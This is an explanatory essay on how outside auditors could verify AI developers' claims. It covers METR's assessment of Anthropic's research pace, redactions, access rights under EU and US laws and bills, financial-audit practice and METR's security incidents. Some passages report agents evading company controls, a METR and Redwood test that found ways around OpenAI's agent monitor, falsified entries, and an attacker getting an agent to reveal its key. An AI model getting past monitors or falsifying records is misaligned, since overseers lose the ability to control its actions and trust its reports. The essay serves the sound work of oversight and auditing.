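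METR's estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure may mean Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, so part of the apparent acceleration would be measurement error. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a poor guide to Anthropic's pace. Comparisons between companies are also less reliable than comparisons among Anthropic's own models. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on that organisation, explains that Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, mostly from public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, with few results connecting the two.

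METR judged overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This range is rightly wider than the 95% interval, which covers random error under one analysis but not the choice of analysis. Both ranges apply only to benchmark-like tasks, and METR was uncertain how closely progress on these tracks progress on less clearly defined work.

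### Why the cause is harder to estimate

METR guessed that AI causes most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80% of it. If progress is now twice as fast as before, the natural reading is that it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. In general, with a speed-up of *S* and an AI share of *q*, the pace without AI would be

1 + (1 − *q*)(*S* − 1).

Errors in the two estimates therefore compound. If *q* is 80%, AI adds about a quarter of the old pace when *S* is 1.3, but 1.6 times the old pace when *S* is 3. If *q* is only 50%, progress without AI would have sped up to 1.5 times the old pace.

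More benchmark scores would improve the estimate of *S* but not of *q*, because the company's AI tools, staff and computers all changed together over the period the scores cover. To estimate *q*, METR had to rule out other explanations. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, a question that internal data can largely settle. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. The main cause of the acceleration may therefore have changed since October 2025, even if a single straight line fits the whole period.

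New training methods are one such factor. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that on three of four measures, models trained to reason step by step jumped ahead of other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Developers had made several related changes within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computation for each answer. Changes like these could double the pace of progress even if no AI system helped with the research.

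Another possible cause is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which is different from the computing power that goes into training the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

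software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

In this model, doubling the pace of progress through labour alone requires 3.5 times as much labour, but if R&D compute grows in proportion, doubling both is enough. Doubling labour without the extra compute would have raised the pace to only 1.46 times the old one, so labour alone accounts for less than half of the increase. This fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below 50%.

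Whether that contradicts METR depends on what "without AI" means. If Anthropic would have bought the same computers anyway, the extra experiments are a separate cause. But if it bought them because AI had enabled researchers to use them, as Tadepalli's argument assumes, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so AI is indirectly responsible for both. Tadepalli's division is more useful to a government deciding whether to restrict R&D compute, which is one of the policies the post favours. AI's total effect, which METR asks about, may be higher even if both sides agree on every number.

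Cotra works in the other direction, from the speed-up to what it implies about researchers. Capabilities depend on both software improvements and training compute, so if training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour has increased, labour must grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so sustaining the pace for months requires even more labour. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes researchers' labour about ten times as productive.

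This tenfold gain is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report informally, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But METR had doubted similar self-reports in May. METR also found that AI by itself cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described early signs that this could change soon. Anyone who doubts the tenfold gain has reason to suspect that the speed-up is less than twofold, that AI's share is lower, or that compute for experiments grew faster than Cotra assumed. If compute grew proportionally, the gain required at the outset would be only two- to threefold.

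Giving Anthropic's best internal model to a random half of its research teams would provide more direct evidence. But the teams share code and discoveries, so teams without the model would benefit from the work of teams with it, and comparing the two groups would understate the model's effect.

### What readers can infer from a redacted assessment

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's agreement. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether important findings depended on what it removed. METR wrote that its published descriptions cover every redaction that mattered for its conclusions, although it found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

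| Subject | What METR saw | What readers can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | A graph, the estimates and their ranges |
| Steps behind that progress | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress | That METR saw such evidence |
| Future pace | Details of bottlenecks, and forecasts | That METR found no clear bottleneck to further acceleration |
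| AI's share of the speed-up | Internal analyses, data on AI use, and interviews | The guess of about 80%, with most of the reasoning removed |

Readers can therefore test the estimate of the trend, as dprkay did with the published graph, but they can do little to test the estimate of its cause. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the private version.

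Letting a company redact what readers see does less damage than letting it choose what evidence the auditor sees. At Anthropic, METR based its conclusions on the wider evidence and could publish them freely, so the redactions limited only what readers could check. The dropped check on computing power is closer to letting the company choose the evidence, because METR never got to examine that evidence.

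How much readers should learn from METR's conclusion depends partly on METR's honesty. METR disclosed that it took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this suggests that METR misreported what it saw.

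Readers also have to trust METR's judgement, which matters more here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Honest and competent people could have reached different conclusions from it, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about how to put it together. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project judged that progress was about twice as fast.

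Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI causes most of the speed-up. The reader also expects the auditor, METR, to endorse this claim 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. METR's endorsement should then raise the reader's belief to 75%. If clearer evidence cut the 30% to 10%, the endorsement should raise it to 90%. By contrast, adding a 1% chance that METR would endorse the claim regardless of the evidence lowers the 75% only to 74.6%. For this reader, doubt about METR's judgement matters far more than doubt about its honesty, and seeing the evidence is the main way to reduce doubt about its judgement.

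METR doesn't seem to have found what it expected, since Mowshowitz writes that its team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the team interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit an existing belief, but it doesn't make other mistakes less likely.

Readers who cannot see how an auditor reached a conclusion can also overlook its limits. AP (2026) summarised the finding as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. Cotra concluded from the public report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold already. Anthropic had said in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on expected progress rather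 than progress observed from current models. The threshold allows for either, but outsiders can do little to check the expected progress without the redacted forecasts and bottleneck analysis.

### The argument for publishing the evidence

In September, before the assessment came out, Cotra argued for "evidence transparency", meaning that outside investigators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra reasoned that auditing companies' safety claims would achieve little while the science is immature and the claims are too vague to verify, and that the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk and about what companies do to manage it.

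The next premise is that the world will eventually need shared technical standards, which people cannot agree on without a common understanding of the facts. Competitors find it legally and socially hard to exchange detailed information in private, so they mostly learn about one another's safety work from publications, which rarely contain enough detail for another company to copy a method and test whether it works.

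Cotra adds that outside scientists should help set the standards because they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from moving fast. These scientists currently know too little about what happens inside companies to contribute effectively.

The last premise concerns the evaluators. If an evaluator investigates a company and reports only a verdict, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the investigation was rigorous or lenient, and the company could choose friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. If the evaluator also publishes its evidence and methods, other scientists can judge its work. They still have to trust that the evaluator is not lying about the evidence, but they no longer have to accept its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

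Cotra accepts that this is an ideal. Investigators have limited time, and companies have secrets to protect. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on methods but not its code or the instructions given to its AI readers. Cotra still thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as its investigators could.

Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. For example, publishing a document that showed which changes had sped up Anthropic's training could help rivals make the same changes. This reason is commercial, but it can also be about safety. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

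This case conflicts with Cotra's argument for publishing more than the Hugging Face incident did. Learning how a rival monitors its agents can help a company make its own agents safer, but learning how a rival doubled its pace of research can help it go faster. The details that would help scientists check METR's estimate of the cause may also help competitors. Cotra's argument is therefore strongest for safety practices and weaker for algorithms and training methods.

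The case for publishing some of the evidence about speed is still fairly strong. A rival would gain little from knowing how many of the 15 interviewees thought AI was the main cause of the speedup, or how METR weighed the possible explanations. Ratios with the underlying quantities removed might also be safe to publish, though a ratio for one stage of training could reveal where the gains came from. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic redacted only what its stated reason required, because they would need to see the redacted material to check.

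Other people could test METR's judgement without the evidence being made public. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and the company's other evidence. Anthropic could also give the same data to a second team of evaluators and ask them to estimate the speed-up and AI's share before seeing METR's answers. If the teams agreed on the trend but gave AI shares of 80% and 40%, readers would learn how much the 80% depends on who interprets the evidence, without Anthropic revealing its training methods.

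## Access rights in laws, standards and contracts

METR could study the pace of Anthropic's research only because Anthropic agreed. An auditor with a legal right to the same evidence would not need the company's consent, but current laws covering AI developers mostly require companies to report on themselves. Several American proposals would require more than self-reporting, as the older rules for auditing company accounts and large online platforms already do.

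| Arrangement and status | Who may look | At what, and when | Who selects the records or tests | Estimands it could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: law, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents on request; the model itself if documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | The Commission | Maxima; rates on test tasks; some past events |
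| EU code of practice: voluntary | Evaluators whom the developer appoints | The model, mainly around its release | The evaluators choose their tests | Maxima; rates on test tasks |
| California's SB 53: law since January 2026 | State officials | Summaries of internal risk assessments, usually every three months; incident reports | The developer | Whether a reported event happened |
| New York's RAISE Act: law from January 2027 | State officials | Similar plans and reports | The developer | Whether a reported event happened |
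| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Models, before internal or public use | Depends on the final text | Maxima; rates on test tasks; perhaps trends |
| MONITOR Act: bill | Independent verification organisations | Models, before release | Depends on the final text | Maxima; rates on test tasks |
| FRONTIER Act: bill | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models | Depends on the final text | Maxima; rates on test tasks |
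| Amodei's November 2026 plan: proposal | Outside evaluators inside companies | Models and company practices, continuously | Not settled | Potentially all except causal effects |
| Anthropic and METR: contract | Six METR employees | Internal tools, documents and staff, while the arrangement lasts | METR, within its permissions | Rates; past events; trends |
| METR's four-company pilot: completed agreement | METR | The best internal models and answers to questions, for one month | METR chose tests; companies supplied records | Maxima; whether a known event happened |
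| Financial audit: law | An auditor whom the company appoints | All accounting records, every year | The auditor | Totals; error rates |
| Digital Services Act audit: law | An auditor whom the platform appoints and pays | All relevant data and premises, every year | The auditor | Rates; past events; some trends |

What an auditor can estimate depends on who selects the records. Officials who rely on the developer's reports can learn that an incident happened but not how often such incidents occur. Evaluators who can test a model can look for the worst it can do and measure how often it misbehaves on their tasks. To estimate rates in real work or follow them over time, an auditor has to sample the company's own records. No arrangement in the table clearly lets an outsider order an experiment, such as giving a new model to a random half of the teams, so an auditor still needs the company's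 help to estimate a causal effect.

### Law in force in Europe, California and New York

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through an interface, or to the source code.

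Because these experts answer to the regulator, this is the strongest right of access to a model in current law. Its value to an auditor of internal activity is less clear, because lawmakers wrote the Act mainly for models that companies place on the EU market and exempted much of the research and testing before that point. The Commission could ask for records of a released model's internal use, but its power over a model that never leaves the company is uncertain.

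The Commission also published a code of practice in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Signatories agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as running their own tests. The evaluators should get enough time, and the suggested minimum for most evaluations is 20 working days. After release, signatories must also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing the version with the fewest safeguards helps evaluators estimate the most a model can do, because filters can hide some of its abilities.

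The code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, and send the state's emergency office a summary of their internal-use assessments, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require it to hire any or give them access to its records.

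State officials receive the developer's own account of its activity, and a rise in reports may mean only that the developer has become better at detecting incidents. SB 53's whistleblower protections give officials a second source, but employees cannot report incidents that nobody at the company has noticed.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting government check their claims. The law is partly meant to generate evidence for later laws, but to do that well, California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Illinois and New York have adopted similar frameworks.

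New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Faster reports help the state respond but do not give it more of the company's records to sample.

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. The paper proposes a single report that would satisfy all three. A company would write one whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and could generally focus on its most capable or riskiest internal model. This keeps the work manageable but gives officials little evidence about how often agents running on the company's other models break the rules.

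### Proposals in the United States

Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None is law as of early December 2026. The bills differ in whether a model needs approval before release, how binding the safety standards are and who conducts the evaluations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

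The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public deployment. Testing only before release would miss internal use, which can begin months earlier. The regulator could also limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. To enforce the limit on growth, the evaluators would have to estimate trends, so they would probably need compute records and internal test results as well as the models.

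The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. When its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, they were still seeking advice on the text, Representative Don Beyer said in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until July 2028.

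The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both would rely on independent verification organisations rather than direct government testing. Under a licensing system, a developer that withheld evidence would risk losing its approval, giving it a much stronger reason to cooperate than the promise of a good report. But even a strict test before release would miss models that the company uses only internally.

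Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill circulated by Anthropic. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess both a developer and its models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

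That threshold would be hard to apply to a rare behaviour. An auditor may be confident that agents get around the company's controls in 0.1% of runs but unable to show that any particular disaster is imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now.

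Dario Amodei outlined a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. It would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An evaluator inside the company could use that time to study how the developer's agents behave in practice, but only if the rules gave the evaluator a right to see the logs.

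Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the White House's SI Force wants the leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This requirement is easy to check, but it doesn't specify how much the auditor may see. A developer could meet it with an auditor who reads only the documents the company supplies.

In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition of campaign groups argued that voluntary access reaches only as far as companies allow and that audits should be mandatory and independent (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The argument is sound, but a mandatory audit can be just as narrow if the law lets the developer set the scope.

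### Access by contract

For now, contracts give outside auditors their deepest access to internal activity. When Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR in October, it said the goal was to close the gap between what evaluators and developers understand about the developers' systems. Anthropic was also in early talks with other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes, but METR may disclose that there are redactions. These terms are clearly better than those for Jurkovic and colleagues, whose review Anthropic could have blocked entirely.

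The term "employee-like" does not fully define the scope of access, because employees at a large company do not all have the same permissions. If an ordinary engineer at the example developer can read the transcripts of 30 of the 40 teams, employee-like access gives the auditor 75% coverage. A member of the security staff might be able to read them all. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets a more useful standard, under which evaluators from several organisations would get access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

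An auditor with such an account should ask for a list of the systems it cannot open. Without that list, the auditor cannot tell whether a search found nothing because nothing happened or because the relevant team keeps its records elsewhere.

Known arrangements at other developers have been shorter or narrower. The four-company pilot that METR ran earlier in 2026 covered only one month. In October 2026, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee ran the test and found several new ways to get around the system. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, so a count of the system's alerts would have left out all activity in those runs.

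Earlier in the year, a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic, looking at some of its monitoring and security systems. Short visits like these are suited to finding a maximum. To measure how often agents get past the monitors, or whether this is becoming more common, the evaluators would have to return and sample real runs under comparable conditions.

### What financial auditors do when evidence is missing

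Financial auditors also read only a sample of a company's records, but the law usually gives them the right to see all of the records. In the United Kingdom, for example, an auditor may see a company's books at any time and can require its employees to explain them. Knowingly misleading the auditor is a crime. The auditor, not the company, decides which invoices to check.

One common method makes large items more likely to enter the sample. Suppose a company's books record €100 million owed by customers, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of up to €2 million. The auditor draws individual euros at random and checks the invoice that each one belongs to. If none of the *n* euros drawn leads to a false invoice, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the false share of the total. Setting this bound to 2% gives an *n* of 150. An invoice for €100,000 is 1,000 times as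 likely to be sampled as one for €100, which is appropriate because an error in it could matter 1,000 times as much.

Agent runs have no equally simple measure of importance. An auditor could count runs with access to the model's weights more heavily, but would have to judge by how much.

Sampling from the books also cannot reveal a debt that the company never entered. Auditors look for missing entries by starting from evidence outside the books, such as delivery notes or later payments, and checking that each item appears in them. An AI auditor could do the same with the job scheduler. If the auditor draws 300 agent runs at random from the scheduler and finds a transcript for every one, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of scheduled runs lack a transcript. Missing transcripts could then change the violation rate among scheduled runs by less than one percentage point. The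 auditor would still need another source to find runs that agents start outside the scheduler.

International auditing standards require a financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence to consider how much the gap could matter. If the possible effect is material (large enough to influence someone relying on the accounts) but confined to one part of them, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for that part. If the possible effect is material and pervasive, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or, in some cases, resign.

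An auditor's right to withhold its opinion can have great force. In June 2020 EY, the auditor of the German payments company Wirecard, refused to approve the company's 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts in Asia existed. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. But EY had approved the accounts in earlier years, so the right helps only if the auditor demands good evidence.

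### Audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act extends compulsory audits to companies whose activity looks more like an AI developer's. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates for society.

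The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. It must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must explain anything it could not examine. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will respond to the recommendations. It can remove confidential information from the public version but must send the complete report to the authorities.

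These rules would allow an auditor to estimate many of the quantities that matter at an AI developer. An auditor could, for example, draw a random sample of a platform's decisions to remove posts and estimate how often it failed to give users a reason. Testing whether a company has met its duties can be much harder. Whether it has taken "reasonable" steps against a risk depends on a standard someone must choose, and two auditors with the same data may choose differently.

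AI companies' safety claims have the same problem. As Cotra warned, they are too vague to verify. This is a good reason to start with narrow legal duties that an auditor can check by counting, such as logging every agent run or having a person review certain code changes.

### Which rules would transfer to AI

The rule on missing evidence would transfer most easily. An AI auditor can adopt it without a new law, because it restricts the auditor's claims without limiting what the company may keep secret. The auditor can also use the worst-case bounds for missing records to decide when a gap is material.

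In the earlier example, the auditor could not read the transcripts of four of the 40 teams, so the company's violation rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. If the limit is 15%, the auditor can give a clean opinion. If the limit is 3%, the auditor should give a qualified opinion that covers only the other 36 teams. If the auditor must determine whether any agent copied the model's weights, and only the four unread teams have access to the weights, the auditor should give no opinion.

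METR already follows part of this practice by disclosing important redactions and dropped checks. Financial standards would also require the wording of the conclusion to reflect the missing evidence, so that a newspaper could not easily report the conclusion without the exception.

The rule has much less force in AI, however, because developers can carry on without a clean opinion. A company that sells shares to the public, by contrast, needs audited accounts, and American securities regulators generally do not accept accounts when the auditor has withheld its opinion. A licensing law such as the MONITOR Act could give the rule more force in AI by refusing approval to a developer whose auditor could not get enough evidence.

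The Digital Services Act's duty to open data and premises would also work well for audits of AI developers, although only a law could impose it on an unwilling company. It should cover the complete list of agent runs, because a developer that had to disclose only the "relevant" ones could decide what counts as relevant before the auditor draws a sample. The Act's annual schedule would be too slow where the use of agents doubles every month, since activity would grow about 4,000-fold in the year after an audit. An auditor would do better to sample continuously and publish at set intervals.

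### Leaks

Developers' strongest objection to wider access is that each outsider who holds their secrets may lose them. METR's experience supports this concern. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two security incidents from spring 2026. As far as METR could tell, neither exposed sensitive information to the attackers.

In March a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had meant to protect it with a login, but a fault in a largely AI-written app silently turned the login off. An attacker found the server and asked an agent to reveal its access key for public AI models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credit. METR did not notice sooner partly because its normal work involves a very large number of queries, and partly because the developer had given it the credit free, so no bill arrived and no spending limit applied.

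The second incident came closer to exposing a developer's secrets. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to leading models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query an internal database, which was supposed to contain nothing sensitive but included some outputs from restricted models. An outside researcher found and reported the fault. The attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered how to use it.

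METR sorts company data into four categories, from published results to highly sensitive information such as training methods and internal incidents. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six finer levels of confidentiality for METR's staff. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. Such tiers limit the damage one careless person can do. But in the May incident, the barriers around the most sensitive data could not protect data that METR had put in the wrong place.

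METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a head of security and improved its monitoring. Auditors can also reduce the risk by leaving the records on the developer's systems. METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's equipment, so they have less reason to keep copies elsewhere. If 2,000 employees at the example developer can already read its transcripts, six visitors using the same machines increase the number of people with access by 0.3%. If five outside organisations kept copies and each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 10%.

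A secure enclave could restrict access further. This is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot easily read or change. The auditor's software would run inside it on the company's records, and only agreed results, such as the number of violations, would come out. This would work well for a rate that the auditor can define in advance. It would have been a poor way to study the agents at OpenAI, because the investigators discovered falsified entries while following up something else.

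### Independence, cost and the supply of auditors

Working inside the company makes leaks less likely but gives the auditor more reason to stay on good terms with it. After Amodei first proposed embedded evaluators, SE Gyges argued in the post *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take back any authority METR had. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to the people under audit would usually have to withdraw from the audit.

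Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate. This rule addresses the simplest financial conflict but not friendships or the hope of a future job. Rotating auditors would help with those. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to hand over after five years, and the EU generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. An AI auditor could replace two members of a six-person team each year, so that each member served three years and four people always knew the company's systems. Without that overlap, a change in the measured trend might reflect only a change of auditors.

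The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end METR's access however honest METR's staff are. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot withdraw its supervisors' legal powers. Of the current proposals, the SAFE AI Act addresses this problem most directly, by making the evaluators government employees, though the government would have to recruit people with the necessary skills.

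The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, stresses that few organisations can carry out such assessments securely and rigorously, and that no technical standards exist for testing the most advanced models. It adds that repeating a developer's tests in full is costly, and that outsiders cannot repeat some tests without seeing trade secrets. According to the Forum, developers currently decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. This may use scarce experts efficiently, but it also lets developers choose which of their claims assessors check.

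Suitable staff are in short supply, but the shortage could be overcome. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for 11 weeks. Repeating it every quarter at six developers would take about 13 full-time people and answer only one question. A full audit of a company would take many more. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so finding suitable staff is probably a bigger obstacle for it at present than money.

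A developer that pays its auditor directly can hire a different one after a bad report, even if the fee never depends on the result. If the law required yearly audits of every large developer, the government could instead collect a fee from all developers and assign the auditors itself.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when no qualified auditor is available. Under the EU code's exception, a developer that searches for one and finds nobody can go ahead without an outside evaluation. A stricter rule would also require the developer to state publicly that nobody outside the company had checked its claims.
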